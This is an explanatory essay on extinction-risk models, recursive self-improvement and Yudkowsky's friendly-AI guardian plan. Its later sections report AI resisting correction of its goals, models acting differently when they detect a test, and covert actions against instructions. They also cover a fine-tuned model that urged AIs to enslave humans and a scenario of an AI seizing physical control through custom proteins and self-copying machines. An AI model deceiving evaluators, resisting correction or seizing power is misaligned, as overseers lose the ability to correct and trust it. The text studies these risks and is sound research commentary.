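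Another reply appeals to uncertainty. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that nobody should be very confident either that humans will survive for a billion years or that they won't. Moderate doubt about whether the risk will last can greatly change the estimated value of the future. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to the two-century window and a 90 percent chance to a constant risk of 20 percent should value the future at about 68v, seventeen times its value without the window. Nearly all of that comes from the 10 percent chance of a window, so the estimate depends heavily on how good the reasons are for believing in one.

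The same critique suggests that a constant extinction risk might be well below the 0.1 percent a year associated with the economist Nicholas Stern, since Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. A lower risk would lengthen the expected future even if the danger were not temporary, but it would also make the roadmaps' emergency measures harder to justify.

### What could bring the risk down for good

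People who believe in a risk window usually think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive. As Thorstad notes, future technology will probably be even more powerful, which suggests that the risk will rise. For the danger to be temporary, something has to reverse that trend, and in the example it has to reduce the risk two-hundredfold.

Sagan's reason for thinking the danger temporary was space settlement, which is also the idea behind Musk's planned colony on Mars. People on several planets could survive an asteroid strike or a supervolcano on one of them. But Ord estimates the natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, against one in six for all existential risks. He attributes most of the rest to dangers such as engineered pandemics and hostile AI. Thorstad agrees with Turchin that space colonies would not stop a hostile AI, and he thinks a pathogen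 could reach them too. The astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a better case for settlements around other stars, which would have years of warning if nothing can travel faster than light. Thorstad grants this, but such settlements are many millennia away. If the risk were 20 percent a century, humanity would have an 11 percent chance of surviving the first of those millennia.

Sagan also thought the deeper problem was power without wisdom. Ord develops the idea by treating humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which could acquire "civilizational virtues" such as patience and prudence even if its individual members stayed much as they are. Thorstad objects that neither explains why such virtues should grow quickly or how they would reduce the risk so much. Some governments have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and some countries have held citizens' assemblies, but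 Thorstad expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

Humanity may need less wisdom than this implies. Sagan's surviving civilisations set limits on what people may do, and a country can adopt a limit without its people becoming wiser in general. Political institutions would then have to keep the limits in force after the people who agreed to them had died.

Thorstad considers something like a world authority when he discusses unity, one of Ord's virtues. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people merged with all the others, the new state would have twenty times as many citizens to protect, and so at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. For China or India, each with more than 15 percent, the factor would be below seven. Thorstad thinks even a twentyfold gain is far too small.

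But this calculation covers only the motive for preventing extinction, and states also create danger because they fear one another. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. A world authority that ended this fear would remove a cause of the risk, and its population size would not limit the benefit.

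The authority might not last long enough. The safe world in the example is worth 999v only because humanity lasts a thousand centuries on average, and the authority would have to keep the risk low for all that time. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today, or their successors, could last that long.

A guardian AI might provide the permanence that human institutions lack. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. His argument therefore does not rule out that such an AI could lower the risk permanently, a possibility that matters a great deal to the roadmaps. His formula still shows how reliable the guardian would have to be. If it had a 1 percent chance per century of failing in a way that killed everyone, the world under its protection would be worth 99v, a tenth as much as the safe world in the example.

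### The case for going faster

Another reason to expect a lasting fall in risk, according to Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies will pay more for safety. In *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, he argued that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The 2024 model formalizes the argument, starting from a world with no safety policy.

In that first version, the chance of catastrophe per year depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk is the sum of these yearly chances over all future time. One can also add it up over levels of technology, by multiplying the risk per year at each level by the time spent there:

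X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

Here δ(A) is the yearly risk at level A, Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, and the chance of surviving for good is e^(−X). If humanity crosses some range of technology twice as fast, it spends half as long there and runs half the risk. This holds even if the yearly risk rises for a time. If X is infinite, a catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary speedup makes no difference.

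In this model, stopping leads to extinction because a constant yearly risk eventually kills everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk might be lower than it is today, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again.

In the model so far, the safety of advanced technology is only an assumption. The next version adds a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. Technology sets the highest possible consumption, A, and people consume a share x of it. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α · x^β, where β > α > 0. Better technology therefore raises the risk if x stays the same, and lowering x reduces it. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare and survival becomes more valuable to them, so at some point it is worth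 giving up a great deal of consumption for safety.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, γ measures how fast the benefit of further consumption declines. If γ is greater than 1, the best policy eventually lowers the yearly risk fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is eventually certain even under the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence favours a value above 1. They call the resulting rise and fall in risk an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution.

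Their simulation treats 1949 as its first year. In it, the risk is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall around 2049. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The simulation is not a forecast, because it takes the present risk from Stern and its peak date was chosen partly to make the illustration clear.

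Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020, for treating consumption as the source of the risk. Advances in technology make AI and engineered viruses more dangerous, whatever people consume. He also noted that protective inventions can be dangerous, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could push them towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands his criticism, and the level of technology does now affect the risk directly. They still assume that governments choose the best policy. Thorstad doubts that governments will, because each country bears only part of the loss from extinction and would rather leave prevention to others. This objection seems more damaging, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves warn that bad policy could overturn their result.

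The result also requires all technologies to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures improve on a fixed timetable. The total risk can then go from finite to infinite, leaving no chance of long-term survival. Turchin's advice to hurry is therefore safe only if vaccines, inspection and AI control advance as fast as the dangers they are meant to limit. This is why Bostrom wanted to change the order in which technologies arrive.

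Step risks weaken the argument further. If each invention carries its own fixed danger, as in Russian roulette, the total danger is the same whether the inventions come quickly or slowly, and only stopping avoids it. Speed does harm if making several inventions at once is more dangerous than making them in turn, as it might be. Good safety policy can offset this when one measure, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, covers many experiments. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster growth improves both consumption and safety up to that rate, beyond which it raises consumption but reduces safety.

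A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* thought that the case for speed fails if the peak of risk is high enough, as it might be with advanced AI. The commenter preferred to keep the same rate of growth and flatten the peak by spending more on safety. For a pure state risk, a high peak alone is no reason to slow down, because the higher the peak, the more risk is avoided by crossing it faster. The objection holds if the peak is a step risk, or if people could use the years before it to prepare.

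### The case for delay

Binder models that situation directly. Humanity can launch a superintelligence now or wait while researchers make it safer. Until the launch there is a background risk of extinction, and after a successful launch humanity is safe for good. If the background risk is d per year and the chance that a launch at time t fails is q(t), the chance of reaching the safe future is

e^(−d·t) × [1 − q(t)].

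Waiting helps as long as the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger percentage each year than d, the yearly background risk. If the launch risk q shrinks at a steady rate a, the best time to launch is when q has fallen to d/(a + d). With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and a launch risk that shrinks by 10 percent a year, that is when the launch risk reaches about 1 percent.

If the launch risk were 20 percent today, that would mean waiting about thirty years. The total risk, including the background risk during the wait, would fall from 20 percent to about 4 percent. On the same assumptions, the ten-year postponement in *AI 2040* would offset its added background risk if it lowered the launch risk by one percentage point. Delay looks safe here because the assumed background risk is so small. A pause that set off a war, or that left several secret projects competing with each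 other, would raise that risk.

Binder adds that a government afraid of being destroyed by a rival will use a higher d, because it counts threats to itself as well as to humanity, and will then accept a more dangerous launch. A published safety technique could even increase the risk to humanity if it made the launch just safe enough for such a government to go ahead.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the choice from the standpoint of people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, namely ageing and disease, which cause most of the world's 170,000 daily deaths. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would give them about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises their life expectancy when (1 −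 x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the promised medicine, and would be 33 percent if people could expect 60 years instead of 1,400.

The 97 percent applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, waiting is often best, though usually for less than ten years. He expects safety to improve fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it directly. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

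Much of the difference between this advice and a thirty-year wait comes from whether the background risk is one person's death or human extinction. A person with 40 years left has a yearly risk of death of about 2.5 percent, twenty-five times the figure used above for humanity. In Binder's formula, with the same rate of safety progress, that raises the acceptable launch risk from 1 percent to 20 percent. If launching today carried a 20 percent risk, someone concerned with their own survival would launch at once, while someone concerned only with the survival of the species would wait for decades. At present rates, nearly two billion people would die during that wait.

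In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, on whose behalf Bostrom had argued for years. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of universal death in exchange for living to a thousand, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom answered that he was examining one component of a more complex ethical view and would not necessarily endorse it all things considered. He had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but wrote in his preface to the forum version that it "might never get done". In 2003, in contrast to the 2026 paper, he had argued that even very long delays could be best for humanity if they made extinction less likely.

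All these calculations assume that the decision-maker can keep to the chosen launch date. Bostrom thinks competition largely determines how soon the capability arrives, but that companies and governments may have more control over the pause before launch. However, the first company to finish can use that pause only if it expects no rival to launch in the meantime.

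## Seed AI: can a small program improve itself into a powerful one?

Turchin's chart leaves out the seed AI, the weaker system that would have to improve itself into a superintelligence. The idea goes back to I. J. Good's 1965 proposal. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

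Good's argument begins with a machine that already outperforms everyone. Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a system that starts out far less capable, and used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his design for a benevolent AI. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. Such a system might start with minimal intelligence and reach or exceed the human level after many rewrites.

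Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, explained why an AI might have general intelligence while its design is still crude. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so the ancestors of humans accumulated very complex brains before any of them had general intelligence. Human designers can plan many parts at once, so they could start with a crude version of a complete mind. Even a crude general intelligence would then be a tool for building the rest.

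Such a seed would be small compared with a human mind, but it would not be a short program. Yudkowsky warned that "primitive does not mean architecturally simple". He compared the parts of a mind to organs, because a person without a heart dies rather than just working less efficiently. He also blamed many of AI's past failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence.

### Learning, assistance and self-improvement

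*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction between ordinary machine learning and recursive self-improvement to Yudkowsky, who held that recursive self-improvement must increase a system's capacity to improve, and not only its performance at some task. Arthur Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s, an example of ordinary machine learning, got better by playing, but it always learned by the procedure Samuel had given it. The strictest version of recursive self-improvement is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such a proof would be possible for few useful changes to real software.

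An AI that helps engineers is also not a seed AI, because people decide what it should work on and whether the result is good. The improvement stops if these people stop working.

A company that automates its research is harder to classify. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a loop of improvement can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers without any one program rewriting itself. The key question is whether the gains from one cycle increase the capacity to make further gains, and a rising share of AI in the work does not prove that they do. So a company could improve recursively without having a seed AI in Yudkowsky's sense, but it would depend on staff, data centres and money that a self-contained program might not need.

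### How the loop could speed up or fizzle

Suppose a seed AI finds a way to reorganise its memory so that it can compare more designs in an hour. It makes a copy of itself with this change and tests whether the copy is better at designing AI. If so, the copy replaces the original and looks for the next improvement. The test measures skill at design but not the goals of the resulting AI.

Many improvements do not feed back in this way. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, can translate its own code and run faster afterwards. But it does not get better at finding new ways to translate code, so the process ends after one round. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from around 1980, could revise its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought its results were significant, though perhaps mildly exaggerated, but the revisions never led to runaway self-improvement.

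In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom summarised the process in one relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, whether from people or from the system. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort each further improvement requires. A self-improving AI adds to its own optimisation power, but recalcitrance may rise as the AI uses up the easy improvements.

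In this illustrative example, a seed AI starts with an ability of 1 and supplies all of its own optimisation power, in proportion to its ability. At the start, it improves by 100 percent a year.

| Recalcitrance as ability grows | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 2 to 4 | Time from 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the square of ability | 18 months | 6 years | 24 years |
| Stays the same | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
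| Falls in proportion to ability | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |

If recalcitrance rises with the square of ability, improvement slows. The AI keeps getting better at design, but the problems get harder faster than its ability grows, and by the time its ability reaches 8, it is improving by less than 2 percent a year. If recalcitrance is constant, ability reaches 1,000 in about seven years. If recalcitrance falls, the formula gives infinite ability at the end of the first year. No real machine could do that, so some limit that the formula leaves out would have to slow the growth.

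The example also shows that a self-improvement loop can easily slow down. If recalcitrance rises steadily with ability, even slowly, the percentage gain shrinks each year unless an outside source, such as more hardware, adds optimisation power.

This is why Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. They ask how much faster new discoveries come when the level of technology rises by 1 percent and the number of people and amount of compute stay the same. If discoveries come more than 1 percent faster, progress accelerates by itself. In industries from farming to semiconductors, they speed up by well under 1 percent, and steady progress has required ever more researchers.

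A loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and the AI can improve only one. Even if it reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect them where AI is good at some parts of research and poor at others.

### Why a seed might be small

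Nothing in the loop requires the system to be small. The claim that a few people with ordinary computers could start an intelligence explosion needs further premises:

- A few key insights separate present knowledge from a working seed, rather than thousands of minor inventions.
- The seed needs little hardware, and so do its early successors, so their progress does not have to wait for new chips.
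- A small group finds the insights first, and its seed gets far ahead before larger organisations can copy it.

Recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, must also stay low all the way from the seed to superintelligence. Otherwise, a small group could build a seed whose self-improvement stalls along the way.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed this picture with Yudkowsky in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in ability.) Yudkowsky argued that a modest change in design can bring an enormous gain, since humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees with similar brains, and that an AI working on its own design could make such changes repeatedly. Hanson thought that intelligence consists mostly of many tools and pieces of knowledge, each useful in a limited area. In his view, no single project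 could produce them all, so it would have to trade with the rest of the world, which would keep pace. He noted that farming and industry had each sped up economic growth without letting one small group take over.

Both men relied heavily on analogies. Yudkowsky later tried to restate the question in economic terms, asking what returns come from reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* noted that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones, and quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg on the "notable lack of models".

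The AI industry has since developed more as Hanson expected, with thousands of people in competing companies contributing to it and quickly copying each other's methods. But today's leading systems are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. They learn from text with fairly general algorithms, whereas Hanson admired Cyc, Lenat's later project, in which people typed in common knowledge by hand.

### A cheap design that nobody has found

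The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that a compact superintelligence is still possible. He thinks somebody will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, that needs far less compute than large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He does not expect those models to become superintelligent, however much compute they get.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as one learning algorithm running in a hundred million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution changed them little after the human line split from the chimpanzees'. People invented both farming and spacecraft with that one design. Byrnes therefore believes, unlike Yudkowsky in 2002, that intelligence has a fairly simple core.

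Byrnes guesses that an AI with human ability could run, and even learn from scratch, on something like a single gaming graphics card. Once the new design began to look important, he would expect superintelligence within two years, after perhaps thirty person-years of further research at most. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, assumed millions of person-years for a comparable advance.

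He expects so little further research because the new system would learn differently from a language model. Language models imitate human writing, so they quickly gain existing human knowledge but have difficulty going beyond it. A brain-like AI would have to start from nothing, as the program AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed a lot of work to match a skilled human and very little more to become far better than any human. If a brain-like AI behaved the same way, it would have overcome most of the obstacles before it became useful.

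In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes predicts a sudden rise in capability because recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) would be low, even if optimisation power (the effort put into improving it) stayed the same. He argues that the AI would already be very capable at everything else by the time it could do excellent AI research, so self-improvement would only shorten the last stage. His argument still starts from a small program, but it depends little on that program improving itself.

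The cortex shows that some physical system can do what humans do, but not that a cheap computer can. Critics point out that a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. By one rough estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime. A gaming card running at about 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 95 years to do that many. Byrnes's guess is right only if the brain's algorithm can run with far less memory and computation than the brain uses.

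Still, the hardware could be cheap even if this guess is much too low. A thousand cards could perform the same number of operations in five weeks, and by one estimate that much computing costs about $200,000, which many universities could afford. If a brain-like design needs no more than this, the main obstacle is that nobody knows the algorithm.

Critics doubt that such an algorithm could remain undiscovered while companies spend billions looking for better ones. Several rival designs for language models perform about equally well, which suggests that scale matters more than a new idea. But those designs are similar in many ways and may share the same limits. Byrnes grants that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier, but he cites exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and arguably the nuclear chain reaction.

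Other critics expect a slower rise, because an AI that is fast and easy to copy would be useful while it was still worse than people at many things. Byrnes replies that a slow rise requires an obstacle that takes years to remove, and he cannot think of one. His failure to think of one is weak evidence about a system nobody has built. His argument makes a small seed AI plausible but gives no strong reason to expect one soon.

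### Self-improvement at the large laboratories

The self-improvement observable today happens inside companies with very large computing budgets. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic had not reached that point and did not consider it inevitable, but thought it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

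By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Claude let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

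Claude does best when people set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedup depends on how slow the original code was, so it does not mean Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast.

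Claude has also run a whole research project. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) investigate whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

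Claude is weaker at judging what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had made a bad decision and asked its models to suggest a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

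OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. By its own measurements, the company has built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still had to step in on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the agents produced, and people set the research priorities.

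Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate post the same weekend asking companies to slow down voluntarily and calling for mandatory safety rules.

The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 80 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this problem, since its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

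Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell the systems, and in some tests the companies' own models judge the results. Outside measurements support the same trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete half the time. That length has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. But METR's tasks do not measure how much faster a laboratory makes discoveries. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the Anthropic estimate, and these figures are also self-reported. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

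### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues, from METR and several universities, have tried to estimate whether AI research could now accelerate without more people or compute. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their figures, tripling the efficiency of algorithms, so that the same result needs a third of the compute, adds about seven points to the index. If each point made research about 15 percent more productive, a seven-point gain would nearly triple research productivity. In their model, that is roughly enough to triple efficiency again, and the cycle could repeat. Below 15 percent per point, each round would bring a smaller gain than the one before.

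They estimate the actual figure has been about 9 percent. Claude gained 16 points on the index between early 2025 and mid-2026, and if researchers became four times as productive in that period, their productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. Researchers would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach the threshold. The true figure is probably lower than 9 percent, because the fourfold gain comes from Anthropic's survey. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, would mean about 4 percent per point.

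The threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort triples. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a return of 9 percent would be enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but is getting stronger and could become self-sustaining soon.

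*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report in which Philip Trammell argues that even if AI research were fully automated, limits on doing it in parallel could still hold back progress. When each experiment depends on the result of the last, they have to be run in sequence, however many AI researchers there are.

All this makes self-improvement more credible than it was in 2008, but makes it less credible that the process could start from a small program. Anthropic says most progress comes from scaling a system up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with major ideas arriving years apart. That counts against the premise that a few key insights would be enough, at least for the present kind of AI.

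The evidence against the hardware premise is more direct. By one estimate, 90 percent of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. A small group could not afford to repeat those experiments. Improvements in algorithms have also helped large models more than small ones, so a program that kept redesigning itself on the same few computers might soon stop improving. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods suited to large models because those were the models they were building. If so, there may be good methods for small machines that few people have looked for.

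A group without large data centres therefore has little chance of winning this race with the methods everyone now uses. Its best chance is an idea the large laboratories have missed. Byrnes expects that once such an idea became known, tens of thousands of people and organisations could use it to train a superintelligence, and inspectors who watched only the large data centres would miss most of them.

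## Friendly AI as guardian of the world

In the 2000s Yudkowsky wanted the builders of the first superintelligence to design it to protect humanity from all other dangers, partly because he thought the alternatives were worse. In his 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he wrote that halting a dangerous technology tends to require everyone's compliance, which he considered impossible. He thought a worldwide political campaign would take decades to win. Raising a hundred million dollars for a research project would also be hard, but he considered it vastly easier, and the project would have to succeed only once.

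The plan depends on four premises:

1. The first superintelligence could stop all rival projects and every other extinction risk.
2. Its makers can give it good goals, and those goals will survive as it improves itself.
3. They can do this at the first attempt.
4. They may do it on behalf of everyone.

### Could one AI stop everything else?

Yudkowsky argued that the future might depend mainly on whichever mind first passed some threshold of intelligence. He cited humans as a precedent, because they developed speech and technology slightly earlier than their close relatives, chimpanzees, and ended up with all the power.

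An AI would need some way to act on the physical world. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a very fast AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made proteins by courier, and gets someone to mix them. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that builds better ones, until the AI has machines that copy themselves atom by atom. He imagined this taking about a week. A friendly AI with such machines could cure diseases and dismantle weapons as easily as it could stop a rival AI.

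Each step of this story could fail. Programs can now predict the shapes of many proteins, but nobody has used those predictions to build a self-copying factory, and laboratory experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Yudkowsky admitted that the scenario was only something he had thought of. He replied that an AI blocked on one path would look for another, as a hacker combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer. This makes the premise hard to refute or test.

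He also argued that if he was wrong about a sudden jump in intelligence, people could switch to making most AIs friendly, and the work on the first AI would still be useful. He worried more about plans designed for slow progress, because those could fail catastrophically if the jump came.

Even a very capable guardian would have to use force. Turchin argues that an AI able to take over the world must at some stage be a military AI, and this applies to a friendly AI too. It would have to stop people who resisted, including governments with nuclear weapons. In Yudkowsky's scenario, its advantage is so great that nobody can fight back. If its lead were smaller, its makers would have to arm it before they could be sure of its goals, and other states would have a reason to attack before it was ready.

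### What extrapolated volition asks the AI to compute

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a friendly AI should work out what humanity would want if people understood more. He did not trust any short list of moral rules, because people have hundreds of drives and an AI that followed ten of them perfectly would ignore the rest. It might, for instance, keep everyone safe at the cost of their freedom. The programmers' own morality might also contain errors as serious as the past acceptance of slavery.

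His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. For a whole population, the AI would have to do roughly the following:

1. Build a model of each person's mind, from a brain scan or from less direct evidence.
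2. Correct the false beliefs in the model, as with the diamond.
3. Work out what the person would conclude after thinking for longer and more clearly.
4. Work out what the person would want after becoming more like the person they wish to be.
5. Work out how people would influence one another as they developed, since nobody forms values alone.
6. Estimate how far to trust each result. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
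7. Look for wishes on which many people's volitions agree and which few strongly oppose.

The fourth step can overrule what a person has decided. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect others. He actually hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the killing, so it leaves the killing out of his volition.

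The last step weighs how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky also thought the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the results were too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

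He meant the calculation only as a starting point. Its most important output would be humanity's answer about what should replace it, which might be another AI, a constitution, or no AI at all.

The procedure has a gap at the fourth step. Yudkowsky's rule is to extrapolate people as they would wish, but the AI needs some method for finding out what they would wish before it can apply the rule. One person hopes to become wiser by studying science and another by going to church, and an AI that followed each path might arrive at two different versions of Fred. Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable starting methods might reach different final answers, and said he could accept this as long as each led to a good world, though someone who expects to dislike one of those worlds has less reason to accept it.

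Predicting what people will want in a thousand years may also seem odd when one could wait and ask them. The best reply is that a guardian would have to make some irreversible choices immediately. But this is an argument for a guardian that makes as few of those choices as possible, a much more limited guardian than Yudkowsky was proposing.

### Would the goals last?

An AI can be expected to keep its goals if it evaluates every change to itself by those goals, because it will reject a change that would give its successor different ones. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that keeping a goal fixed through self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory.

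But a mistaken goal would be just as stable as the right one, and the AI would resist programmers who tried to correct it. Yudkowsky saw this early on and wanted goals that people could still correct however many times the AI rewrote itself. No one has produced an accepted design for such a system.

Today's language models do not fit Yudkowsky's picture very well. Nobody writes down their goals; training shapes their behaviour, and researchers have to infer from tests what the models have learned. The models understand ordinary human wishes far better than his examples of failure might suggest. In one example, an AI trained to make people smile fills the solar system with tiny smiling faces. A current model can easily explain why nobody would want that, but an AI can know what people want without acting on it.

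Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a small change in training can affect a model's behavior in unrelated areas. They further trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers recommended that AIs enslave humans. The effect disappeared when users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. A self-improving AI would go through many changes, and this experiment suggests that even a change with a narrow purpose could affect its conduct in general.

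Other results are more encouraging. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained models not to take covert actions against their instructions. The rate of such actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models sometimes detected that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the improvement may be smaller outside the tests. Anthropic's experiment with a weak model supervising a stronger one is also encouraging, though it is less certain that the result applies to full-size models.

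These experiments show that training can greatly improve a model's behaviour, but they test the premise only indirectly because none involved a system that redesigns itself. A failure rate of 0.4 percent may be good enough for a chatbot, but a guardian that nobody could switch off would need a guarantee against failure. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) see no robust means of controlling such systems.

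### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky accepted, as Turchin later did, that the makers of the first superintelligence would have to get it right on the first try.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the 2008 chapter, compared civil engineers with alchemists. Engineers cannot predict how every bridge will behave, but they can choose a design they understand and add a margin of safety. Alchemists expected to get gold from lead without knowing why it would work. He thought the obvious way for a catastrophe to happen was for people to believe mistakenly that an AI would be friendly. He did not think ignorance about friendly AI was deadly if people knew they were ignorant.

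He had made this mistake himself. At sixteen, he thought a powerful enough mind would turn out well without any special effort. He recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that even after he acknowledged the problem of friendliness, he did not emotionally believe he could fail.

Extrapolated volition includes several safeguards against such errors. The programmers need only a starting method good enough to find a better one, and an AI that can't make sense of humanity's wishes is supposed to stop. Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome.

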